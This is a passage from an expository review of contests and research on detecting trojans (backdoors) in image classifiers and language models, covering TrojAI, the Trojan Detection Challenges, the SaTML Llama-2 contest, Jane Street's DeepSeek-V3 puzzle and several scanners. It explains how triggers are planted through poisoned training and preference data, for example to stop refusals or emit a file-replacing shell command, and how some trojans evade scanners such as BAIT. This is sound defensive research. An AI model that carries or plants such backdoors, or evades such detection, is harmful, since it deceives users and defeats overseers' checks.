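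The results on large language models were much less encouraging. In round 19, every trigger in an official model had to work more than 95% of the time. The researchers found 12 models that performed well on ordinary questions but had no triggers that met this threshold. They reran the best detectors from four teams, all of which had scored 100% in the official round. The new scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as guessing.

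With only 12 such models, the exact scores are imprecise, but a fall from perfect to chance is hard to attribute to luck. A detector that looks for text the model produces with near certainty would struggle when the model is less certain. The experiment therefore suggests that some of the perfect scores depended on how thoroughly the organisers had trained the trojans into the models.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

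Clean models can have weaknesses that look just like trojans. If most cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without tampering with the training data. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". Trigger inversion tends to find them. For example, ABS recovered antler-like patterns from clean models.

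Success rates do not always distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. In the object-detection rounds, patches optimised against clean models could work more than 50% of the time. For many of the real trojans, the best pattern ODSCAN recovered worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because those models responded only to patterns very close to the exact trigger.

Natural trojans were especially common in round 2, where the organisers had not used adversarial training. This training makes a network more resistant to small malicious changes in its input. Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, announced that the organisers had varied it for round 3 to see how it affected detection.

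Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, tests whether a suspicious pattern is natural or planted by changing activations inside the network. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the network label deer as horses. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that accounts for the normal difference between the two animals. Copying these neurons' activations from a horse image into the processing of a deer image should make the network label the deer as a horse, and the reverse should also work. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that account for the difference between deer with the patch and deer without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch resembles the features of a horse and Ex-Ray treats it as natural; otherwise, the patch is probably a planted trigger.

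This check improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use the same kind of intervention to test what a component does. Ex-Ray does not fully count as an interpretability-based method, because it runs automatically and nobody has to understand the neurons it selects. But it is probably the best evidence from TrojAI that examining how a pattern produces its effect can improve detection.

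An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier has sabotaged a model needs to make the distinction. But a company deciding whether to install the model may want to reject it either way, since an attacker can exploit both kinds of weakness.

False alarms matter more outside the contests, where trojans are presumably much rarer than one model in two. If 1 model in 1,000 has a trojan, a detector that catches 99% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean models will flag 99 trojaned models in a set of 100,000, along with 999 clean ones. The share of flagged models that really have a trojan is

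99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

For half the flagged models to be trojaned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. TrojAI's test sets were too small to show that any detector had a rate this low. The largest had 504 models. If half were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The test set for round 19 had only 12 models. If six were clean, which is about what one would expect, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a true rate as high as 39%.

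A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower method detects 90% of the trojans among the 1,098 flagged models and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. About 89 trojaned models and 50 clean ones would remain flagged, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct. Reese and colleagues similarly suggest screening models with weight analysis and confirming the results with trigger inversion. The gain would be smaller if natural trojans caused errors in both methods.

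### Whether this helps interpretability

TrojAI supports the complaint that labelled collections made the simple weight classifiers look better than they were. These detectors did very well when the labelled examples closely resembled the test models, but could fall to chance when they did not. The 2022 detection results are therefore evidence against interpretability only in cases where a defender has closely matching examples.

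But the complaint gives little support to interpretability itself. When weight analysis did worse, the methods that did better were mostly forms of trigger inversion, which do not explain the model either, and one of them, BAIT, did not even need access to the model's internals. TrojAI's test team tried sparse autoencoders and linear probes, but in separate experiments rather than as competition entries. Critics can fairly reply that simpler methods still won when there were few labelled models, though they were not the same methods as before.

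Interpretability could help more with the false alarms. A researcher who needs a day to study one network cannot screen 1,000 of them, but could study the 11 or so that a fast detector would flag at the error rates in the example above, one of which would have a real trojan. Trigger inversion could supply a working pattern for each, but natural trojans also produce working patterns, so someone would still have to find out why each pattern works. Ex-Ray suggests that looking at the mechanism can help. TrojAI did not test whether a person with interpretability tools would do this better than Ex-Ray does automatically.

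## Language-model competitions and the problem of recovering the true trigger

TrojAI's false alarms often came from patterns that acted as triggers although nobody had planted them. Language models can have so many of these unintended triggers that a search almost never finds the planted one. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the best teams could make a trojaned model produce the attacker's chosen text almost every time, but the triggers they guessed were barely more similar to the planted ones than random text was.

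### The 2023 challenge

The organisers started from two openly available Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a harmless-looking sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap makes the model output a command that replaces a system file on a Linux computer. If an application passed the model's output straight to a terminal, the computer would run the command.

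Contestants received every target string, the triggers for 20 of the strings, and the original Pythia model without the trojans. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 strings, with up to 20 guesses for each, but did not have to decide whether the model contained a trojan.

The score was the average of two measures. One, which can be called the forcing rate, compares the model's output after each guess with the target string. The other, recall, compares the guesses with the planted triggers. For target string *i*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give it as

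Recallᵢ = (1 / |*Yᵢ*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers *y* in *Yᵢ*, and the maximum is over the team's guesses *x*. BLEU is a measure from machine translation. It counts the short runs of words that two texts share and lowers the score if the guess is too short. Recall therefore takes each planted trigger, finds the guess that resembles it most, and averages the results.

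Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second in the track for the larger one. Their forcing rates were 97% and 98%, and they attributed the shortfall from 100% to a numerical quirk in how they ran the model. No team's recall exceeded 17%, and random inputs score about 14% to 16% because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance.

Better searching improved the forcing rate far more than recall. The searches mostly swapped one token of a candidate at a time, using gradients to pick promising swaps and keeping those that made the target string more likely. Maloyan and colleagues list forcing rates of 3% to 36% and recall of 8% to 13% for five published methods. The winning team's tuned version of one of these methods had a forcing rate of 98.7% and a recall of 16.7%. Simple evolutionary algorithms could also force the target strings using only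 the model's inputs and outputs.

### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

The searches looked for text that made the target string as likely as possible, and the planted triggers were usually not the best text for this. Straznickas and colleagues showed this by starting searches at the planted triggers themselves. A search stayed at its trigger if the trigger was a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it made the target more likely. This was true of about a third of the planted triggers in the smaller test model. Searches that started at the other triggers moved to different text.

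Training teaches the model to respond to 1,000 particular triggers and to behave normally on a sample of other text, but it cannot cover every possible string. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²³ strings of just five tokens. Some of them will happen to produce the target more reliably than the planted trigger does.

The organisers had tried to reduce the problem by training the test models to resist standard searches. In the practice-phase model, only 5.5% of the known triggers were local optima. The extra training probably accounts for much of the improvement, and it also made the target strings harder to force from a random starting point. How exactly a model responds to its planted trigger therefore depends on its training, and an attacker need not make the trigger easy to single out.

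Maloyan and colleagues tried several other search objectives that might have favoured the planted triggers, but none did. Straznickas and colleagues also tried to work out mechanistically what the organisers had done to the models. They say the organisers' extra training prevented this, though they still thought that mechanistic interpretability tools "might give traction" on the problem. They don't describe which tools they used, so their failure is weak evidence about any particular method. It is still useful evidence, because there is no record of a leading team trying a mechanistic approach in the 2022 challenge.

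Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target string's trigger finished much faster, sometimes within three steps, when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated string. Another contestant, Anshuman Suri, reports in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that halfway through a search for one target, the model would output the target strings of other trojans. Starting from known triggers raised Suri's score from about 20 to about 30. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the trojans are connected somehow inside the model, and say they would begin with this if they continued the work. An interpretability researcher might look for an internal state that the triggers share.

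Later research has found unintended triggers in other models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that, in 2026 experiments with several kinds of attack, words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Some words also affect a model's output simply because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". The detector proposed in that paper has to exclude such words, just as an image scanner has to avoid mistaking antlers for a trigger.

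Whether an unintended trigger is good enough depends on the defender's goal. It can show that a model is capable of producing a malicious command, but similar searches can also force bad outputs from models that nobody has tampered with. Blocking it would leave the attacker's own trigger working. Suri points out that the exact trigger could also help a developer trace the poisoned training data to its source and exclude that source from future training.

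### Universal triggers in Llama-2 models

Entrants came much closer to the planted triggers in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. For the contest, Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. They also simulated a malicious annotator who added a secret string to some prompts and preferred the harmful answer whenever the string was there. Each finished model refused harmful requests unless the prompt included its string.

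For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. They were not given a list of target outputs. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Without a trigger, the average scores were between 1.8 and 3.2. The table compares the planted triggers with the best of the 12 valid submissions.

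| Model | Planted trigger | Score with planted trigger | Best submitted score | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | −7.0 | Unrelated string |
| 2 | Digits and symbols | −7.1 | −7.0 | Shared some of the symbols |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | −5.9 | −5.6 | From the winning team, TML |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | −7.1 | No tokens in common |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | −7.3 | Missed only the exclamation mark |

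Over the five models combined, TML's strings lowered the score by about 91% as much as the planted triggers did. Krystof Mitka, who came second, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and recovered the fifth model's trigger except for one missing exclamation mark.

Only two submitted strings elicited more harmful output than the planted trigger, both on the fourth model. In the 2023 challenge, by contrast, searches routinely found strings that worked better than the planted triggers. The amount of poisoning may explain part of the difference. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the training data to make the triggers strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough. They leave open whether the winning methods would work at a lower rate.

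TML and Mitka also used token embeddings to narrow the search. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear often. Since all five models started as copies of the same one, the tokens of a trigger should have unusual embeddings in the model trained on it. TML measured how much each token's embedding differed between two models and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest differences. A large difference could come from either model's trigger, so TML compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists.

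For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens out of 32,001. The number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion, which made it practical to replace tokens at random and keep any change that lowered the score. For two models, TML could also use gradients to guide the search, because those models usually refused in nearly the same words. One of these searches produced TML's string for the fourth model, and that string beat "ILoveAppleJuice".

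The comparison seems to have mattered most on the fifth model. TML and Mitka scored −6.7 and −7.3 there, while no other team scored below −1.3. Cod, the third-placed team, relied on a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined its best strings. The algorithm did reasonably well on the first four models but had almost no effect on the fifth.

Mitka's solution also depended on a person reading the results. For the fifth model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The solution partly resembles an interpretability-based method because it rests on an understandable reason why certain tokens should stand out, but it does not explain how the phrase stops the model from refusing.

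Rando and colleagues received no submission that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. They think it could help detect such trojans and show which parts of a model separate safe answers from harmful ones. They also warn that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting point and different triggers, so the winners' shortcut may rarely be available.

### Scanning a single suspicious model

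The scanners of 2025 and 2026 are designed to work with less help, usually by making assumptions about the trojan. BAIT, which did well on TrojAI's language models, avoids the problem of unintended triggers by searching for a fixed target text instead of a trigger.

BAIT's average AUROC of 98% comes from tests on 153 models. Reese and colleagues report that the target texts for some of these models came from the 2023 challenge. BAIT had to find target texts that the contestants had received at the start, which makes the result more impressive, but it did not have to recover the triggers that the contestants had failed to find. It can work without a model's weights, but it needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which not every online service provides.

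Attackers can also exploit the assumption about a fixed text to avoid detection. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes trojans that respond to the length of the input rather than to any word in it. BAIT flagged neither these models nor the clean ones. On the trojaned models, it either found no target or produced an unrelated text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) mentions another evasion, in which the attacker trains the model to use parts of the target text in harmless answers.

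In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for models with public weights that looks for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research behind it. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. A model trained on poisoned examples may reproduce parts of them, including the trigger, when it generates text freely. TrojAI's organisers had seen a similar leak in models that could complete their own trigger phrases.

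*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trojan responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the trojan, and that text, an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. This was a hard case for the scanner because the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase, but an attacker can choose a broader trigger as easily as a test team.

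*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of recovering triggers on a much larger scale. The researchers built about 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some judged unsafe messages to be safe, and others became negative about everything or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and does not know for certain whether the model is trojaned.

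Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. As in the 2023 challenge, they found strings that got around the model's safety training without resembling the trigger. Hughes and colleagues then tried a simpler method they call a look-up. They put the planted trigger in a list with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

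These results are probably too favourable. The candidates always included the planted trigger, and Hughes and colleagues inserted each one at the position where the trigger had been during training. A real defender would not know that position or whether the trigger was among the candidates. Testing every token in a vocabulary is feasible, but testing every phrase of several tokens is not. Ranking first also means little if most other candidates work too. In one model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th.

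To separate planted triggers from other strings that work, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the models. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds approximately to one direction in its activations. They measured the activity along this direction, *B*, and then asked how strongly the input *x* and the model's parameters *θ* act on it together:

*σ*₁ = ‖ ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x* ‖

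The bars stand for the greatest factor by which this matrix of second derivatives can stretch a vector. When the model refuses a prompt, *σ*₁ should be large because *B* is sensitive to the parameters involved in refusing. A planted trigger should make it smaller by directing the computation around them. The test is the ratio

*ρ* = *σ*₁(prompt with candidate) / *σ*₁(prompt alone)

Discarding candidates with *ρ* above 0.8 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For attacks on sentiment, the sentiment direction was used instead of the refusal direction.

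This is a modest success for interpretability, since an idea about how the model represents refusal helped to distinguish strings that looked the same without looking inside the model. But the method only filters candidates, so somebody still has to find the trigger first. Hughes and colleagues also report that they could not recover the trojans from the directions, because a trojan's representation often differed from that of the behaviour it caused.

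Their experiments also show that the "true trigger" can be hard to define. They trained one model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. It had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A defender who reported that category would have described the model's behaviour better than one who listed the attacker's phrases, but would score badly on a measure like recall.

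Hasan and Hossain's method needs the least access to the model, since it uses only the model's output text. It begins with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, up to ten times. This is meant to make the text drift towards what the model saw during fine-tuning. They tested six trojaned models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each. At least one chain of prompts exposed the trojan in five of the six models, whereas repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model.

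Only 19.2% of the chains succeeded, which is 23 out of 120, and there were two false alarms. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 chains would expose a trojan with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 99%

The chances of revealing the trojan clearly differed between models, since one model's trojan was never revealed. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps kept all five detections, removed the false alarms and used 60% fewer queries.

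The test was also easy. Trojan examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so text that drifts towards this data is very likely to reach them. Most belonged to one category, attempts to obtain passwords and other credentials, with triggers such as "show my login credentials". One of the supposedly unrelated starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The method takes little enough compute to try on any downloaded model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no trojans.

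*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a contest on the Hugging Face forum, is a harder test. It has seven models: one openly demonstrates the trojan, five are decoys, and one has a live trigger that contestants must find. The organisers say every published scanner they could run on the models missed it, and a couple of scanners rated a clean model more suspicious than the trojaned one.

### Jane Street's puzzle

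In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find trojans in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants had the weights, but few could afford to run models of this size, so Jane Street also let them send prompts and read activations through an online service. Contestants also had a much smaller warm-up model. Unlike in 2023, they knew neither the triggers nor the target outputs.

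*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to the official results, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the trojans in the other two.

Several contestants had thought they were doing better than they were. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, listed all three large models as solved. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* more cautiously reported that the first model wrote less secure password checks after the instruction "Current year: 2025." but not after the same words without the colon. The result was repeatable and resembled the well-known trojan triggered by the year, but it was not what Jane Street had planted.

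*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* ran gradient-based searches on all three large models and found strings that reliably made each model repeat a particular word, such as "REF" or "Secret". It then checked whether these strings could be accidents. Searching for one model's word in another model worked much less well, and the searches found no reliable triggers for any of the words in the original DeepSeek-V3. These were sensible controls, but the result for the first model was wrong, and Jane Street credited nobody with solving the other two. Planting the real trojans may have changed each model in other ways, and the searches may have found these side effects. If so, comparing a model with its original can show that somebody has changed it without showing what the change was for.

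The warm-up was easier because contestants could run it themselves and identify the public model it came from. They computed the difference between the two sets of weights and exaggerated it:

*W*(*α*) = *W*(original) + *α* [*W*(trojaned) − *W*(original)]

With *α* at about 5, the model began to write out the digits of the golden ratio without a trigger. This suggested that the trigger might be another mathematical constant, and contestants soon found that questions about pi worked. The planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports finding so many working prompts that it seemed for a while that none of them could be the right one.

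The same contestant solved the first large model on the last day, after weeks of comparing activations had failed. The contestant again began by subtracting the original weights, then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its most important directions, and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to these directions. In three neighbouring early layers, many of the tokens contained a capital O or a full stop followed by an O. The contestant gave the lists to Google's Gemini model, which suggested prompts. Given a small grid of O's and full stops, the trojaned model counted each cell's neighbours and drew a new grid, following the rules of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The second large model treated the same grid as an ordinary drawing.

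This is the best result for an interpretability-based method in any of these language-model contests. The contestant formed an understandable hypothesis about what the changed weights responded to, which led to the planted trigger. Ordinary prompting would have been unlikely to produce such a grid by chance. However, the method required the original model and gave no solution for the other two.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports nearly the same analysis of the first model with a different outcome. The team looked at later layers, where the closest tokens included "renewable", "clean", "energy" and "temperatures". These words shared a theme, but it had nothing to do with the trojan. Contestants could therefore use a list of related words only as a source of hypotheses, and they still had to find a prompt that produced the hidden behaviour.

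## Contests built to test interpretability tools

Lists of related words gave Jane Street's contestants hypotheses to try, but nobody measured how often those clues led them to the right trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues measured something similar for image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted trojans whose triggers are easy to name, such as a fork or a green star, then showed people the output of an interpretability tool and asked them to identify the trigger. Even when people saw the output of nine tools and had only eight answers to choose from, they were right slightly less than half the time.

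### Twelve triggers that people can name

The network was a ResNet50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on a version of ImageNet with a small share of altered examples, which planted 12 trojans, four with each of these kinds of trigger:

- A patch showing a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. A picture with the clownfish patch becomes an "albatross".
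- A visual style that changes the whole image to look like jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. A picture in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- An object that was in the photograph anyway: a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut. Here the researchers changed only the labels, as Wenger and colleagues had done, so the network learned to call photographs that contain a fork "cicada".

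Half the patch and style trojans work on pictures of any class, while the rest work only on pictures of one particular class. The green star, for instance, makes the network classify wallets as orangutans. The patch and style trojans succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, while those triggered by natural objects succeeded only 31% to 43% of the time.

Security researchers usually worry most about invisible triggers, but Casper and colleagues chose visible ones because they wanted to know whether a tool helps a person understand the fault.

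### Attribution maps and an edge detector

Attribution methods, which produce saliency maps, can reveal a trigger only when given an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues supplied such images to test whether the maps would at least highlight the trigger patch.

They tested 16 methods on 100 images with patch triggers, using the ResNet50 and a second network of an older design. They compared each map *a* with a mask *m*, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, by calculating the correlation

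*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − mean *a*)(*mᵢ* − mean *m*) / √[ Σ(*aᵢ* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*mᵢ* − mean *m*)² ]

where *i* runs over the pixels. A map that highlights the patch evenly and nothing else has a correlation of 1, and a map unrelated to the patch has a correlation of about 0. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and ignores the network altogether.

Six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average, five of them by a modest margin. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, so it needs only black-box access. Four of the other five also work by altering the image and need only black-box access. Only one of the ten methods that use the network's gradients did better on average than the edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

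This is a poor result for gradient-based explanation, but the test was fairly narrow. It covered only patches and measured the map's overlap with the trigger, not whether a person could learn something from the map. Occlusion may also do worse in other tests, since it is known to struggle with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

### What people recognised

The rest of the study used feature-synthesis tools, which need no triggered image. They use optimisation to create images that the network associates with the trojan's target label. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. For each trojan, 100 online workers looked at these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 saw each tool's images, and another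 group saw the images from all nine tools together.

The tools differ mainly in what kinds of image they can produce:

- TABOR is a version of Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, with extra penalties on the size and shape of the pattern.
- Feature visualisation looks for an image that strongly activates one neuron. Casper and colleagues applied it to the output neuron for the target label and to ten inner neurons that raise this output. They tried two ways of building the image, from waves (Fourier) and with a small pattern-producing network (CPPN).
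- An adversarial patch is a small picture that forces the target label when someone pastes it into other photographs.
- Robust feature-level adversaries are adversarial patches drawn by an image generator, so they tend to look like objects instead of noise. One version adjusts the generator's activations for each patch, and the other retrains the generator to produce many different patches.
- SNAFUE starts from these generated patches and searches about 265,000 real pictures for ones that cause similar activations in the network. It keeps those that fool the network best.

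The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each kind and over all 12.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (Fourier) | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, target neuron (Fourier) | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (CPPN) | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
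| Feature visualisation, target neuron (CPPN) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best tools revealed natural-object triggers more easily than any others, although these trojans were the least reliable. No tool revealed the style trojans, which worked nearly every time. Whether a tool could draw a trigger therefore mattered more than how strongly the network had learned the trojan. A generator that draws objects can produce a fork, but a patch in one part of a picture is a poor way to show a style that covers the whole picture, such as elephant skin.

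TABOR's failure on patches is not very surprising. The planted patches were 64 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, so each covered about 8% of the image. Neural Cleanse had missed triggers this large in Liu and colleagues' tests, and TABOR's developers had also struggled with large and complex ones.

Showing people images from all nine tools raised the average success rate from 47% to 49%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. For the strawberry patch, 69% of people were right when they saw only the retrained generator's images, but only 35% were right when they saw images from all nine tools. Casper and colleagues still recommend using several tools, because it was hard to predict which would work on a given trojan.

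Feature visualisation of inner neurons was closest to usual practice in mechanistic interpretability, since it is meant to show what parts of the network respond to. With the CPPN images, it scored 24%, compared with 37% for visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that studying neurons one by one turns up features unrelated to the trojan. The test picked neurons automatically and did not let anyone trace their connections, so it does not show what a full circuit analysis would find.

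### How much the survey scores mean

A person who recognises nothing still has to choose an answer. Suppose a share *k* of people recognise the trigger and the others guess evenly among the eight options. The share of correct answers is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/8

and a score of 49% means that *k* is about 42%. But people who see nothing useful probably don't guess evenly. TABOR's images for the style trojans looked like random noise, yet 45% of people chose jellybeans correctly. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise simply looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. A control group that saw meaningless images could have measured this effect.

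The scores also depend on which wrong answers people could choose. For the fork, the options were a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a tap, a stapler and a fork. For the doughnut, the alternatives included a muffin, a cupcake, a Danish pastry and a croissant. With SNAFUE's images, 71% of people identified the fork and 45% identified the doughnut. If the doughnut's alternatives had been objects like a car and a stapler, a vague picture of something round and baked would have been enough to identify it.

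Surveys are slow and expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21% for any tool. Organisers of a larger contest would therefore still need people to judge the entries, whereas a program can calculate an AUROC for any number of submissions.

### The 2024 competition

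Casper's group next invited others to beat the 49% score in a competition for SaTML 2024, the conference that also hosted the Llama-2 contest. The image classifier used was a convolutional neural network (CNN). *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* says the contest differed from the Trojan Detection Challenges in using triggers that people could interpret. It calls trojans a "basic sanity check" for interpretability tools, since many real faults may not resemble them.

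Contestants had six months to produce ten images, or something in another medium such as text, for each of the 12 trojans. They had to submit their code, and the organisers showed the results to 100 new workers. The winner would receive $4,000.

Yun and colleagues, from a laboratory at the South Korean university UNIST, won and set a new record. Their entry fine-tunes an image generator until the patches it produces, called feature-level adversaries, make the network output the target label. The generator can then quickly supply many candidates for screening. The entry refined an approach that Casper and colleagues had introduced in their benchmark, where the original version scored 42%.

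Moore and Shriver, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, came second with FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion), which has three stages:

1. It optimises a patch to force the target label, with a penalty if the patch starts to look like the target class itself. Without the penalty, a search for whatever makes the network output "goose" could simply draw a goose.
2. It passes the rough patch to a program that describes images in words.
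3. It gives the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a clear picture.

FEUD described the fork trigger as a fork on a plate, and also identified the clownfish, the green star and the doughnuts. But it described the smiley emoji as "a yellow object with a face on it" and the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

It got all four styles wrong. For the jaguar style, the description was of a dog standing in grass. That trojan's target label is "vizsla", a dog breed, so the search seems to have drifted back to the target class despite the penalty. The redrawing stage could make such mistakes harder to notice, because a clear picture of the wrong object looks more convincing than a blurred patch.

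Contestants could beat the 49% record by a wide margin without making progress on the style triggers, the hardest third of the benchmark. A tool that revealed every patch and every natural object but left people to guess the styles at random would score (8 + 4 × 0.125) / 12, or about 71%.

The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), took a quite different approach, using concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "striped". Finding such a direction usually requires labelled example images. TextCAVs instead derives it from a word or phrase with the help of a model such as CLIP, then tests how strongly the concept influences the target label. Because this produces a claim in words about what the network associates with that label, TextCAVs is the clearest example of an interpretability-based method among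 the entries. Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth with Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation.

### Four secret trojans

The same network contained four more trojans, all triggered by natural objects, which the organisers had kept secret. Contestants knew the target labels and could use any method, but they had only one guess for each trigger and no list of options. According to MIT CSAIL, Yun and colleagues identified all four, as did Nicolson. The team of Moore and Shriver identified three, with the guesses spoon, basket, chair and plant. The team of Tagade and Rumbelow also identified three, and Nguyen identified one with SNAFUE.

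Finding the secret triggers is in one respect better evidence than the survey, because naming an object without any options is much harder than picking one from eight. TextCAVs came third when crowdworkers judged its output, but its developer used it to find every secret trigger. Words may suit natural objects better than styles, and an expert can also follow up a promising word, which a crowdworker answering a survey cannot do.

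The contestants had several advantages, however. Natural objects had been the easiest kind of trigger for the best tools in the survey, and contestants could check their methods against the 12 published trojans in the same network. They also knew which labels to investigate. A defender with an unfamiliar network would have to examine all 1,000 labels, which at ten images per label means looking at 10,000 images.

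Most of those images would come from labels without a planted trojan, and some would probably show natural trojans, such as a fork for a class of food. The competition did not test whether people could tell these from planted triggers. Every question involved a planted trojan and lacked a "none of these" option, and the competition included no clean networks. A tool could therefore do well in the survey and still raise many false alarms.

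### The missing simple baseline

The survey could not include a classifier trained on weight statistics, because such a classifier produces nothing to show participants. The competition therefore compared interpretability tools only with one another, and did not test whether they help more than simpler methods.

A simpler method was available for the natural-object trojans, because their triggers occur in ordinary photographs. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each trojan. If the objects are as common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each trigger appears in about 33 of them. The fork trojan worked 31% of the time, so the network would label about ten of the photographs with forks "cicada". Someone looking through the images mislabelled "cicada" might well notice the forks, without any optimisation or access to the network's internals.

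Casper and colleagues acknowledge that when a user already has suitable data, checking how the network handles that data may work as well as an interpretability tool. They do not report trying this on the natural-object trojans. It would have been a sensible baseline for the secret trojans, since all four triggers were natural objects and the rules allowed any method. It would not work for the patch and style triggers, which are absent from ordinary photographs.

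### Tools that came from attacks

Most of the successful tools came from research on attacking networks. Feature-level adversaries are a kind of adversarial patch, SNAFUE starts from them, and FEUD begins by optimising a patch. These tools share the main limit of trigger inversion, which is that they can reveal that a fork is the trigger but not how the network gets from a fork to "cicada".

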